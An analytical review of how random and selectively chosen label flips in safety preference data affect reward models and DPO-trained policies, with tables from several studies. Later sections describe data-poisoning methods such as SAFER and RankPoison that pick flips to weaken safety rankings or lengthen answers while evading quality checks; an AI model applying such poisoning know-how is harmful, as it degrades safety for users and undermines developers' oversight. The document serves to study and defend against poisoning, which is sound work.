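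Small differences in the table also aren't very reliable. The reasoning score rose back to 0.724 when the share of random labels increased from 50 to 75%, which more noise can't explain. The choice of loss mattered as much as heavy noise. One of the older losses in the same paper scored only 0.689 on RewardBench safety with clean labels, below the main method's 0.743 with 75% of its labels redrawn at random.

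Afsharrad and colleagues also tested noise that moves labels up or down by one grade. The RewardBench safety score stayed at 0.853 even when they applied this noise to every label. Moving a label by one grade can at most turn a slight preference into a tie, so this "100% corruption" test contains no flips and doesn't show how well safety tolerates them.

Wu flipped 0 to 50% of the labels in Anthropic HH and trained two reward models, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion). At a flip rate of 10%, accuracy fell by 0.9 points. DeBERTa's accuracy was still above 61% at a flip rate of 30% and fell to chance at 50%. The average gap between the scores of the two answers in each pair shrank much earlier, halving at a flip rate of 16.3% for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma.

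The shrinkage formula from the previous section implies that any preference gap halves at a flip rate of 25% or below. For a strong preference of 94%, the gap would halve at about 16%, close to the DeBERTa result. Gemma's gap persisted at higher flip rates than the formula allows, so something besides the average label protected it. Wu suggests that larger models are more robust, but two models that also differ in architecture are weak evidence for that.

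Wu then checked whether the smaller gaps affect the answers a user would see. For each of 200 prompts, a language model generated 64 candidate answers, each reward model selected the one it scored highest, and the reward model trained without added flips scored that selection. The benefit of selection shrank as the flip rate rose and vanished at 50%. This loss was not visible in the flipped reward models' scores for their own selections, which kept rising with the number of candidates, even at 50%.

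A policy trained with DPO also ranks answers, by how much more probable training has made each one, so researchers can measure its accuracy in the same way. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), whose flipping procedure Yang, Tao and colleagues followed, reports this accuracy for cDPO, a cautious variant of DPO. On Anthropic HH, it fell from 63.5% without added flips to 55.3% at a flip rate of 40%. Guessing gives 50%, so the policy lost about 60% of its advantage over guessing.

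The table below collects the results. Most poisoning studies use flip rates under 5%. In that range, Shi and colleagues report safety scores for reward models, comparing the flips they selected with random flips.

| Study | Trained model and data | Random flip rates | Measure | Result, in order of rising flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | T5-Large policy; Reddit summaries and Anthropic dialogue | 5–50% | Win rate against the starting model | Under 10 points lost per 10 points of flips below 30%; 20–30 points above 40% |
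| Nishimori and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct policy; Anthropic HH | 0, 20, 30, 40% | Win rate for helpfulness | 84.5, 81.8, 81.5, 79.6% |
| Nishimori and colleagues | Same model; UltraFeedback | 0, 20, 30, 40% | Win rate for helpfulness | 60.3, 58.3, 57.0, 55.5% |
| Yang, Tao and colleagues | Pythia-2.8B and LLaMA-3.2-3B policies; PKU-SafeRLHF-30K | 0, 10, 20, 40% | Win rate against the chosen answer | 44.2% and 73.7% at 0%; "pronounced" decline, plotted only |
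| *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* | cDPO policy; Anthropic HH | 0, 40% | Accuracy in ranking pairs | 63.5, 55.3% |
| Wu | DeBERTa and Gemma-2-2B reward models; Anthropic HH | 0–50% | Average score gap | Halved at 16.3% (DeBERTa) and 32.6% (Gemma) |
| Afsharrad and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B reward model; HelpSteer2 | 0, 11, 23, 36, 50% (converted) | RewardBench safety | 0.897, 0.885, 0.878, 0.743, 0.480 |
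| Afsharrad and colleagues | Same model | Same | RM-Bench safety | 0.873, 0.839, 0.826, 0.815, 0.398 |

### Why some curves are steeper than others

Part of the disagreement comes from the different baselines for the win rates. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, a win rate of 50% means that training achieved nothing. Nishimori and colleagues compare their policy with reference answers and list no win rate for the model before DPO, so it is unclear how serious their 5-point drop at 40% flipped labels is. The flips removed half of DPO's gain if that model already won 75% of comparisons, but only a seventh if it won 50%.

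The starting model matters for a related reason. Nishimori and colleagues began with the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-3B, while Yang, Tao and colleagues used the base version. A model that already answers well gains less from training on preference labels, and label noise can remove only that gain. DPO raised the base model's win rate by 38 points, all of which depended on the labels. This could explain why the first group saw a gentle decline and the second a pronounced one in models of the same size and family.

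A curve can also look flatter because the judge disagrees with some labels before any are flipped. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, one reward model both labelled the pairs and judged the outcome, so the labels initially agreed with the judge completely, and 20% random flips lowered that agreement from 100% to 80%. If human labels instead agreed with a GPT judge on 65% of pairs, the same flips would lower agreement only to 59%. Every study that uses human or previously collected labels starts with some disagreement of this kind, partly because the data already contain errors. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), for example, shows pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF whose labels are effectively inverted. In the table, "0%" therefore means only that no flips were added, except in Gao and colleagues' experiment, where it also means that the labels fully agree with the judge.

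A second experiment by Nishimori and colleagues suggests that the number of passes through the data may matter more than any of this. They trained a small image network to score handwritten digits, using the standard loss for reward models and 100 passes over 10,000 pairs in which the larger digit was usually labeled the winner.

| Random flip rate | Accuracy with the standard loss | Predicted if errors carry over to new pairs |
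|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.8% | 89.8% |
| 10% | 80.8% | 81.8% |
| 20% | 73.9% | 73.9% |
| 30% | 66.2% | 65.9% |
| 40% | 58.3% | 58.0% |

The last column applies the formula for observed preferences, e + (1 − 2e)p, to the accuracy without flips. The results match it closely enough to suggest that the network memorized the flipped pairs and repeated their errors on similar new ones. Flipped test labels would produce the same numbers, but a network trained with a symmetric loss scored 68.8% at a flip rate of 40%, which would be impossible if 40% of the test labels were also wrong. Flipping 40% of the labels therefore lowered this network's accuracy by 31 points, while it lowered a language model's win rate by 5 points after a single pass. The comparison can't isolate the effect of repetition, because digits and dialogue differ in many other ways, but it does suggest that a tolerance measured over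 one pass may not hold over many.

Some of the steeper curves come from non-random flips. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) reports sharp drops in accuracy for every existing method it tested, with DPO among the most sensitive, but the chance of a flip in that study depended on features of the pair, such as length. A model can learn such a pattern, in which case the errors no longer cancel out.

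Finally, accuracy doesn't measure the size of the gap between the two responses' scores, so a team that tracks only its reward model's accuracy will underestimate how much random flips weaken the reward signal used in reinforcement learning.

### The missing curve for refusals

None of the experiments in the table reports refusal rates or attack success rates at several flip rates, so there is little evidence, if any, of how refusal changes as flips increase. Yang, Tao and colleagues had safety data, flipped labels and two models for judging attacks, but they measured attack success only for policies trained on unflipped labels. *TLRS-DPO* (2026) reports a safety rate from Llama Guard, a model that classifies harmful content, but its noise test uses a single flip rate of 20% and measures general instruction following with the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark.

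Some indirect evidence is available in Yang, Tao and colleagues' results for cDPO. This method trains on each pair as if its label might be wrong, combining the loss for the recorded label with a smaller share of the loss for the reversed one:

cDPO loss = (1 − ε) × (DPO loss for the recorded label) + ε × (DPO loss for the reversed label)

If labels are flipped at random with probability ε, the expected DPO loss on a pair equals the cDPO loss on the unflipped pair. So cDPO on unflipped data approximates ordinary DPO on data with a random flip rate of ε, except for chance variation in which pairs are flipped. Comparing the two methods on the same unflipped data gives a rough idea of how random flips affect attack success. The table uses the verdicts of MD-Judge, one of the study's two judges. HarmBench is a set of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers.

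| Model | Win rate, DPO / cDPO | Attack success on PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, DPO / cDPO | Attack success on HarmBench, DPO / cDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 44.2% / 45.3% | 57.1% / 60.3% | 65.0% / 76.0% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 73.7% / 72.9% | 11.3% / 25.4% | 14.0% / 65.5% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 69.2% / 59.5% | 26.6% / 37.9% | 41.0% / 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.8% / 67.7% | 20.6% / 31.8% | 32.5% / 45.5% |

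Attack success is higher with cDPO in every row. On LLaMA-3.2-3B, the two methods' win rates differ by less than a point, but attack success with cDPO is more than twice as high on ordinary test prompts and nearly five times as high on HarmBench. If random flips act the same way, refusals could fall sharply as flips increase, even if the win rate stays flat.

Yang, Tao and colleagues give no value for ε, so we can't tell what flip rate the rows represent. The HarmBench result for LLaMA-3.2-3B is far more extreme than the others and may be partly due to chance. The second judge, from NVIDIA, classified far fewer attacks as successful overall. Its HarmBench attack success rates for LLaMA-3.2-3B were 4% and 15%, and on Pythia it classified slightly fewer attacks as successful with cDPO than with DPO.

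The effect is surprisingly large given the theory. All these runs set β to 0.1, a light penalty on drift, and at that setting the ideal policy would still refuse almost everything even with many flipped labels. Most likely, training stopped long before the policy reached that ideal. At the start of training, flipped labels cancel part of the push toward refusing and leave a fraction 1 − 2ε of it, so the policy moves less in the same number of steps, much as if the training run had been shorter.

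The results for rDPO, the noise-correcting loss that Chowdhury and colleagues introduced, fit this explanation. On unflipped labels, rDPO strengthens each initial push instead of weakening it, and on LLaMA-3.2-3B it lowered attack success on the ordinary prompts to 4.1%. If the explanation is right, longer training could recover some of the refusals lost to random flips, at least until the policy starts to memorize the flipped pairs.

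### What an average score can hide

Suppose 10 of 1,024 test prompts ask for help with something catastrophic, and flipped labels turn a policy that refuses all 10 into one that answers all 10. The attack success rate over the whole test rises by about one percentage point, which is less than the standard deviation between seeds in Nishimori and colleagues' results. A win rate is even less sensitive to this change, because a dangerous answer counts as one lost comparison, the same as a clumsily worded answer, and a judge who looks for helpfulness may count it as a win.

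At a flip rate of 10%, the accuracy of Wu's reward models fell by 0.9 points, but Wu reports a "preference flip rate" of 11%, apparently the share of test pairs on which the model's preferred answer changed. If so, about 6% of the pairs went from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right. These changes nearly cancel in the average, but a safety team would care which pairs changed, since a newly correct ranking of two recipes doesn't make up for a newly wrong one on weapons. Some of the changes may be ordinary variation between training runs.

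Safety on severe requests may decline less than this suggests. Annotators rarely disagree about these requests, so the preferences in their labels start out strong enough to remain after many random flips. The stable safety scores at moderate noise in Afsharrad and colleagues' experiment also suggest this. But this protection depends on having enough pairs of each kind. If only a handful of pairs cover a danger, most of their labels can still end up wrong.

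Chance determines which dangers are affected in this way. A second random set of flips at the same rate would reverse a different few rare preferences but leave the average about the same. Nishimori and colleagues trained on one set of flips and sampled the answers ten times, which can't reveal this variation. Detecting it would require several training runs, each with a new random set of flips, and a separate attack success rate for each kind of severe request.

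## Are the mistakes in real safety data random?

Safety data contain annotators' mistakes even before researchers flip any labels. If those mistakes are more common in certain kinds of pairs, as they may be, the tolerance researchers measured with random flips may not apply to them.

### What "chosen" means in two safety data sets

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* audits PKU-SafeRLHF (43,452 pairs) and the single-turn part of Anthropic HH (49,388 pairs), using GPT-4o-mini to classify every answer as safe or unsafe. GPT-4o-mini labeled the chosen answer unsafe in 82.2% of the PKU pairs and the rejected answer safe in 87.2% of the HH pairs. Only 16% of the PKU pairs and 8% of the HH pairs had a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one.

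Most of this is not mislabelling. The PKU annotators marked the safer of two answers, and the safer one can still be unsafe. The audit's percentages are enough to work out how the pairs divide:

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | PKU-SafeRLHF | Anthropic HH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Safe | Safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 0.3% | 1.8% |

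Only the last row contains reversed safety labels. In one HH pair, the user asks for Senator Elizabeth Warren's home address. The chosen answer is "Sure, what's your question?" and the rejected one is a polite refusal. The audit's example from PKU-SafeRLHF also looks reversed. A user wants to hide a license plate to take free gas, and the chosen answer engages with the plan while the rejected one offers no help. The paper presents this pair as representative, but by its own counts such reversals are rare in PKU-SafeRLHF.

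A label can be correct even when both answers are bad. Suppose one answer to the burglary question suggests a screwdriver and the other also explains how to disable the alarm. A label that prefers the first answer is correct because that answer is safer, but neither answer is a refusal the policy can learn from. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) describes a pair with two harmless answers. The user asks for examples of boring and entertaining advertising by attorneys. One answer discusses them, the other declines, and the label correctly favours the answer that discusses them.

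Pairs with exactly one safe answer teach refusal most directly. About 2% of these pairs are flipped in PKU-SafeRLHF and 19% in HH, even though flipped pairs make up less than 2% of either data set overall.

The way each data set was built explains much of the difference. For *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) generated prompts separately for each of 19 categories of harm. The answers came from Llama models fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general instruction data set, which helps explain why both answers are often harmful. The HH collection also contains comparisons for helpfulness, so many of its reversed pairs are probably correct by that criterion, but a policy trained for safety still learns from them to prefer the less safe answer.

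On 200 answers to benchmark prompts, GPT-4o-mini agreed with human labels 93% of the time, and in 13 of the 14 disagreements it called an unsafe answer safe. This error can make a pair of unsafe answers look reversed, so the local flip rates of 2% and 19% are rough estimates.

The same paper includes a comparison that hints at how much noisy labels weaken safety training in practice. The researchers built 45,175 pairs from BeaverTails, a data set in which annotators vote on whether each answer is safe. That was about four times as many pairs as in their cleaned set. Averaged over three benchmarks, LLaMA-3-8B gave harmful answers to 72.2% of requests after ordinary DPO on BeaverTails and 22.2% after DPO on the cleaned set. The model also ranked only 63% of held-out BeaverTails pairs correctly, compared with 89% for the cleaned set, which the researchers take as a sign of noisier labels. But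 the BeaverTails pairs cover only 4,617 prompts, and the two sets differ in other ways, so label noise may explain only part of the gap.

### How often labellers agree

Agreement between annotators gives another estimate of the error rate. Ji and colleagues had more than 28 annotators work with AI. They say this made the labels more consistent, but acknowledge that differences between annotators still led to inconsistent labels for categories of harm.

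Lyu and Rahmani compared two ways of producing preference labels with the same language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. In the first, the model answers set questions about the prompt and the two responses, such as whether the user wants step-by-step instructions and whether a response is a refusal. Eight fixed rules then turn the model's answers into a verdict on each response. From best to worst, the verdicts are helpful compliance, justified refusal, partial compliance, unjustified refusal and harmful compliance. The response with the better verdict becomes the chosen one. In the second, the model acts as a judge and gives the verdicts directly.

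The table shows their results beside the checks of judge models in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*. Its comparisons between models that read the prompts include only pairs labeled both times.

| Question | Labellers | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Is this answer safe? | Humans and GPT-4o-mini | 93.0% |
| Is this answer safe? | Humans and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.0% |
| Is this answer safe? | Humans and Llama-Guard-2-8B | 84.5% |
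| Is this answer safe? | Humans and Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.0% |
| Which answer is better? | Rules, with Llama or Mistral-Large reading the prompt | 90.8% |
| Which answer is better? | Rules, with Llama or GLM-4.5-Air reading the prompt | 89.9% |
| Which answer is better? | Rules and direct judge, both using Llama | 79.0% |

The two methods disagree on 21% of the pairs (last row), which sets a minimum for their error rate. If every pair has one right label, at least one method is wrong on each of those pairs, so their average error rate must be at least half of 21%, or 10.5%. If both methods err independently at the same rate e, they will disagree on a share 2e(1 − e) of the pairs, which puts e at about 12%. The true rate could be higher, because both methods rely on the same model and probably share some mistakes, which don't show up as disagreement.

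### Where honest mistakes collect

Some requests are much harder to label than others. Lyu and Rahmani had six people annotate 200 prompts and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement. Kappa was 0.83 for the topic of the prompt, but only 0.45 for whether the user wanted step-by-step instructions and 0.30 for whether the request was for learning or research. People can agree that a question is about chemistry but disagree about whether it asks for a recipe, and that second judgment often decides whether a refusal is the better answer.

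Minor harms may also be harder to label consistently. When Ji and colleagues trained a classifier on their own annotations, it separated safe from unsafe answers with an F1 score of 0.93 (1 is perfect). It scored 0.81 for moderate harm, 0.67 for severe harm and 0.49 for minor harm. Inconsistent labels could explain the low score for minor harm, but so could a shortage of examples.

A language model's mistakes can also lean in one direction. In Lyu and Rahmani's test, the Llama model marked 43 prompts as requesting step-by-step instructions when the human majority did not, and never made the opposite mistake. It marked 36 prompts as having an educational purpose when the majority did not, and made the opposite mistake once. Such mistakes can affect many labels, since changing the answer to "does this prompt ask how to do something?" from no to yes reversed 93 of the 246 labels to which the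 change applied.

The answers shown with a prompt can affect how a model reads it. In an earlier version of the rule-based method, the Llama model reread the prompt alongside each answer, and for 291 of 481 pairs it described the same prompt differently the second time. Lyu and Rahmani then had it read each prompt once, without an answer, and use that reading for both answers. This reversed the labels of 59 of the 291 pairs with inconsistent readings (20%) and 6 of the other 190 (3%). The disagreements clearly aren't spread evenly, though nobody knows which version of each label is correct.

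Sometimes the labelling model produces no label at all. Of the 200 annotated prompts, 22 were harmful requests about self-harm. For 8 of them, the Llama model wrote a message of support instead of filling in the form. It completed the form for all 178 other prompts. A pipeline that drops failed outputs would lose over a third of these self-harm requests, along with the correct labels that could outweigh a few wrong ones.

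Some dangers have little coverage in safety data. In the cleaned set from *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, only 2.1% of the prompts concern malware and cyberattacks, or about 230 of 10,931 pairs. A labeller who consistently misread such requests could reverse half of those labels while raising the overall flip rate by about one percentage point.

Running a judge model again doesn't necessarily reveal its biases. Lyu and Rahmani cite a 2026 evaluation by Norman and colleagues in which two judges gave very similar results across runs (a reliability above 0.95) but were severely biased by the order of the answers. Averaging several runs of such a judge would preserve the bias. Switching to another model could just produce different mistakes. Out of 2,572 prompts, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct labeled 1,382 as educational in purpose, GLM-4.5-Air 771 and Mistral-Large 276.

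Answer length is another likely source of patterned mistakes. *When Human Preferences Flip* models the chance that a pair is flipped as

flip probability = σ(weights × features of the pair + constant)

The features are the lengths of the answers, their perplexity (how improbable the text is to a language model) and the scores that the policy implies for them. For each feature, the paper uses both the average for the two answers and the difference between them. It cites earlier research suggesting that long answers put more strain on annotators and that text with high perplexity is harder to understand. These findings give reason to expect labelling mistakes to depend on the features, but they are not measurements of safety data. If mistakes do depend on length, refusals could be particularly affected, because a refusal is usually shorter than the answer it replaces, and an annotator who habitually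 favours longer answers would tend to mark it as worse.

### What uneven errors do to training

Flips that depend on answer length can make length predict the label. Suppose the longer answer is the chosen one in 5,000 of 10,000 pairs, and 2,000 of those 5,000 labels are flipped. The overall flip rate is 20%, but the rate among pairs where the longer answer was originally chosen is 40%. The shorter answer is then the chosen one in 7,000 pairs, so a model can predict 70% of the labels from length alone.

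*Learning Where It Matters* tested flips of this kind on Anthropic HH with Pythia-2.8B, measuring how accurately the trained policy ranked held-out pairs. When at least 20% of the labels were flipped according to length, Dr. DPO, a variant of DPO designed to withstand noisy labels, did worse than ordinary DPO. This is probably because such methods give less weight to pairs that contradict what the model has already learned, including correctly labelled pairs if the model has learned that shorter is better. The accuracy of the paper's own method, GAPO, declined smoothly and stayed above that of both. GAPO briefly shifts the policy's weights to worsen its rankings, then gives less influence to the pairs whose rankings suffer most. The test did not measure refusals or harmful answers.

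In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured safety after training on uneven label noise. They began with yes-or-no labels on single answers, which for PKU-SafeRLHF came from the severity of the harm. They set aside 5% of the training data with clean labels and flipped some of the rest. The chance of a flip depended on the answer's score from a reward model trained on clean labels.

Their method, CleanRM, estimates two error rates for each answer: μ, the chance that a positive label has become negative, and ν, the chance of the reverse. It chooses these rates so that the corrected labels resemble the clean labels of similar answers. With positive labels as 1 and negative ones as 0, the correction is

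estimated true label = (recorded label − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

If μ is 30% and ν is 10%, a recorded 1 counts as 1.5 and a recorded 0 as about −0.17. For a truly positive answer, these values average to 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17, or about 1, and for a truly negative one they average to 0. CleanRM then applies a similar correction to the reward model's loss.

Pan and colleagues evaluated the reward models by R², the share of the variation in clean test labels that a model's scores explain. On PKU-SafeRLHF, R² was 0.652 without correction, 0.689 with one average error rate for all answers and 0.803 with separate rates. Using the average rate therefore gave about a quarter of the improvement that separate rates gave. This comparison somewhat favours CleanRM, because the researchers made the noise uneven themselves.

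They then used the reward models to train policies with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method related to PPO. Qwen3-8B's safety score on HarmBench was 0.665 with the uncorrected reward model and 0.794 with the CleanRM one. LLaMA-3.1-8B's score rose from 0.522 to 0.696. These results show that a better reward model led to a safer policy, but not how much the noise had reduced safety, because the comparison includes no policy trained on fully clean labels. CleanRM also had clean labels to learn from, unlike the uncorrected model. SelectiveRM, the best of the tested alternatives that used no clean labels, reached 0.727 with Qwen3-8B, about half of CleanRM's gain.

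Noise rates for single answers also differ from flip rates for pairs. Suppose each of two answers has an independent 20% chance of a wrong safety label, and exactly one of the answers is safe. Their order is reversed only if both labels are wrong, which happens 4% of the time. In another 32% of cases, exactly one label is wrong and the pair becomes a tie.

The most direct evidence on preference pairs comes from Lyu and Rahmani, who trained Gemma-4-12B-it with DPO on the same pairs under different labels, using five seeds per condition. They counted refusals on 1,319 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones and on 655 toxic prompts, using a program that looked for typical refusal phrases in the first 400 characters of each response.

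| Source of the labels | Pairs | Refusal of harmless requests | Refusal of toxic requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 45.19% | 86.11% |
| Rules, prompt read once | 465 | 40.82% | 84.98% |
| Rules, prompt read with each answer | 465 | 43.81% | 84.73% |
| Rules, prompt read once | 443 | 40.47% | 85.01% |
| Rules, prompt read with each answer | 443 | 44.61% | 85.07% |
| Direct judge | 443 | 45.58% | 84.76% |

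On the 465 pairs, the two sets of labels differ in 65 places. The labels made by reading the prompt once lowered refusal of harmless requests by 2.99 percentage points compared with those made by reading it alongside each answer (95% interval 1.82 to 4.15). Refusal of toxic requests was 0.24 points higher (−0.04 to 0.53, which includes zero). On the 443 pairs, the judge's labels differ from the read-once labels in 93 places. The read-once labels lowered refusal of harmless requests by 5.11 points compared with the judge's (4.69 to 5.53), and refusal of toxic requests was again 0.24 points higher (−0.10 to 0.59).

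These intervals account only for variation between training seeds. They widened when Lyu and Rahmani also accounted for variation between test prompts, but both differences on harmless requests remained clear.

The result on toxic requests is weak evidence that safety tolerates such errors. Of the 465 pairs, 373 rewarded a helpful answer over an unjustified refusal, and only 90 rewarded a justified refusal over a harmful answer. Gemma already refused most toxic requests before this training, and its refusal rate fell by only 1.0 to 1.4 points under every set of labels. With so little change, the experiment was unlikely to detect a loss of safety caused by the labels. The program also scored answers by counting phrases, so it could not distinguish a harmful answer from a safe one that lacked a standard refusal.

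The changes on harmless requests are larger than expected from random reversals. Under the 1 − 2e rule for early training, reversing a random 65 of the 465 read-once labels should leave about 72% of their effect, shrinking the drop from the untrained model from 4.4 points to 3.1. With the other labels, the drop was actually 1.4 points. This suggests that which labels changed mattered more than how many, but the calculation is rough, and none of the 25 training runs used random reversals to check it. It uses the read-once labels as a reference without assuming they are correct.

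The judge's labels show how concentrated such differences can be. The refusal was labelled the better response in 84 of the 443 pairs in the read-once labels, but in only 11 in the judge's. If the judge recognised refusals as refusals, at least 73 of its 93 reversals were among those 84 pairs. The policy trained on the judge's labels refused harmless requests more often, even though its data rewarded refusal less often. Pairs that reward a justified refusal may help a policy tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but the experiment did not test this.

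Gao and colleagues found in 2024 that the type of noise made little difference at a given noise rate. Their finding is compatible with these results because none of their noise types targeted pairs in which the better answer was a refusal, whereas most of the judge's reversals apparently involved such pairs.

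## How few flips weaken safety when someone chooses them?

In the most direct comparison of random and selected flips, flipping a selected half a percent of the labels was enough to weaken a reward model's safety rankings. Shi and colleagues flipped equal numbers of labels in the same data in three ways and trained a new reward model on each version. The roughly 102,000 pairs came from PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix, both public safety data sets. The researchers started from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion parameters and trained for two passes over the data. They then measured how often each model ranked the better answer first in the safety and chat sections of RewardBench.

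### Equal numbers of flips, picked in three ways

The researchers made three versions of the data. In the first, they flipped pairs at random. In the second, they chose pairs by the gap between a clean reward model's scores for the two answers. In the third, they used their own method, SAFER, to flip the pairs in which 32 safety-related features most clearly favoured the chosen answer. Without flips, the 1B model scored 92.30 on safety and 89.39 on chat, and the 3B model scored 94.86 and 89.11.

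| Reward model | How the flipped pairs were picked | Safety, 0.5% flips | Safety, 1% | Safety, 2.5% | Safety, 5% | Chat, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | At random | 93.24 | 91.89 | 92.03 | 92.84 | 84.08 |
| 1B | By reward gap | 89.86 | 86.08 | 82.03 | 77.70 | 57.54 |
| 1B | By safety features | 83.11 | 79.73 | 78.11 | 71.76 | 91.34 |
| 3B | At random | 94.73 | 94.46 | 93.92 | 93.92 | 84.64 |
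| 3B | By reward gap | 93.24 | 92.97 | 87.84 | 81.08 | 54.47 |
| 3B | By safety features | 86.89 | 84.19 | 82.16 | 75.14 | 90.50 |

On the 1B model, about 510 flips selected using safety features lowered safety by 9 points, while ten times as many random flips caused no measurable drop. The next 4,600 or so selected flips lowered safety by only another 11 points, presumably because the most influential pairs had already been flipped.

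Flips picked by reward gap pushed chat accuracy close to the 50% that guessing would give, so any general quality test would catch them. Flips picked by safety features left chat accuracy near 90%. Flipping 5% of the labels at random lowered chat accuracy by about 5 points in both models, more than it lowered safety accuracy, probably because nearly all the training pairs teach the same lesson about safety and only a few help the model judge ordinary answers.

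A small experiment helps explain why the feature-based flips did little harm to chat performance. Shi and colleagues multiplied the activity of one safety feature by five while the reward model scored 20 safety pairs and 20 chat pairs. The chosen answers' scores rose by an average of 1.04 in the safety pairs and 0.02 in the chat pairs. The feature is barely active in ordinary conversation, so the reward model learns little about chat from pairs in which the feature is strong.

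A team that tested only chat quality would miss this damage, but an ordinary safety test would find it, because the damage appears without a secret trigger phrase.

### Why 510 flips can be enough

The local flip rate explains some of the result at 5%. In the audit of PKU-SafeRLHF described earlier, only 16% of the pairs matched a safe chosen answer with an unsafe rejected one. If the same share holds for the whole mixture, the mixture contains about 16,300 such pairs, and flipping 5,100 of them gives a local flip rate of 31%. By the shrinkage formula, random flips at that rate would cut a preference gap of 2.20 to about 0.63.

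At 0.5%, the same calculation gives a local flip rate of only 3%, but the flipped pairs are the least typical in the data. The same rate among typical pairs would hardly matter. In one high-scoring pair, the user asks for a named man's full credit card details. The chosen answer refuses and the rejected one offers to supply them. The shift from a flip grows with the difference between the two answers' features, a result that *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) restates for strategically chosen flips. Flipping such pairs therefore moves the model further per flip, and mostly in the same direction.

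The advantage of choosing which pairs to flip is sometimes smaller. In a DPO experiment by Pathmanathan and colleagues, flipping a selected 25% of pairs did about as much damage as flipping a random 50%.

### How firm the numbers are

The finding at 5% is firmer than the one at 0.5%. Shi and colleagues repeated the test on the 1B model with twelve other settings of their method. At 5%, the safety score ranged from 63.38 to 80.14, so every setting did serious damage. At 0.5%, it ranged from 83.38 to 91.08, so the main setting, at 83.11, was the most damaging of the thirteen. The median loss at 0.5% was 5.8 points, compared with 9.2 for the main setting.

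The test set is also small, as the safety scores in the table all correspond to whole numbers of correct rankings out of 740. At an accuracy of 92%, the choice of test pairs alone gives a standard error of about one point, so the small rises and falls under random flips could be due to chance. The losses of 9 and 21 points, or 68 and 152 test pairs, are far too large to be explained this way. Shi and colleagues report one score per setting and don't report how much it varies between training runs.

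The safety score also includes harmless requests. *RewardBench* (2024) explains that 250 of its safety prompts only sound dangerous, and the better answer to them is the one that helps. About a third of the score therefore measures needless refusal. Shi and colleagues don't break down the loss, but flips that reward compliance probably caused most of it on the other 490 prompts. If all 152 lost pairs were among those, the rate at which the reward model wrongly prefers the harmful answer on them would have risen by about 31 percentage points.

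The largest gap in the evidence is that Shi and colleagues did not train a policy on these rewards, so we don't know how much of the damage would reach users. The reward models were also small, and larger ones may respond differently.

### Removing pairs instead of flipping them

Shi and colleagues also used their ranking to clean the data. They removed the lowest-scoring pairs, in which the safety features favour the rejected answer, and trained new reward models on the rest.

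| Share of pairs removed | 1B, by safety features | 1B, at random | 3B, by safety features | 3B, at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.30 | 92.30 | 94.86 | 94.86 |
| 2% | 93.06 | 92.57 | 95.41 | 94.59 |
| 4% | 94.20 | 92.97 | 96.46 | 94.32 |
| 6% | 93.33 | 92.03 | 95.56 | 94.73 |
| 8% | 93.38 | 92.84 | 95.95 | 94.73 |
| 10% | 93.42 | 91.22 | 95.76 | 94.05 |

Safety rose in every row, but never by more than 2 points, which is close to the noise of a 740-pair test. The paper also reports some figures inconsistently. For the 3B model with 8% removed, it gives 95.95 in one place and 94.83 in another, and the lower figure would mean no gain. With other settings of the method, the 1B model's score after removal ranged from 90.27 to 94.46.

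Some low-scoring pairs do look mislabelled. In one, the user asks how to exploit someone's personal information without getting caught, and the chosen answer goes along with it while the rejected one advises against it. Another low-scoring pair is labelled correctly. The user asks how to "poison the atmosphere" in a story, the chosen answer gives writing advice, and the rejected one refuses to help with poisoning. A filter that removed many pairs like this would discard the examples that teach a model when refusing is wrong. Shi and colleagues similarly say the gains stop growing after 4% because heavier filtering discards rare but informative borderline cases.

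### When the selector wants something else

An older experiment, *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023), did train policies, but its flips were meant to make a model write longer answers without reducing safety enough for the model's owners to notice. Longer answers cost more when a provider charges by the token. The method, RankPoison, selects flips that reward length and avoids pairs of answers to which a clean reward model gives very different safety scores. The team flipped 5% of the harmlessness labels in a version of PKU-SafeRLHF with about 330,000 pairs, then used PPO to train LLaMA-7B on the resulting reward model. A separate classifier judged whether the policy's answers were harmful.

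| Flips in the training data | Average answer length (tokens) | Reward model's safety accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.1 | 69.92% | 7.41% |
| 5%, RankPoison | 85.6 | 68.95% | 9.90% |
| 5%, RankPoison without its safety filter | 116.1 | 65.76% | 16.67% |
| 5%, "Random Flip" | 73.5 | 69.86% | 13.65% |

Wang and colleagues drew their "Random Flip" pairs only from those in which the chosen answer was the shorter one, so the experiment has no condition with truly random flips. Every flip rewards length, and since refusals tend to be short, many flips probably also reward a harmful answer over a refusal. That could be why the "random" flips harmed safety more than the selected ones, a result that appears at first to contradict SAFER.

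Comparing RankPoison with and without its filter is more informative. Both versions flip 5% of the labels and lengthen answers, but leaving out the filter raises the share of harmful answers from 9.90% to 16.67%. The flip rate is therefore a poor guide to safety unless one also knows what the selector was trying to change and preserve.

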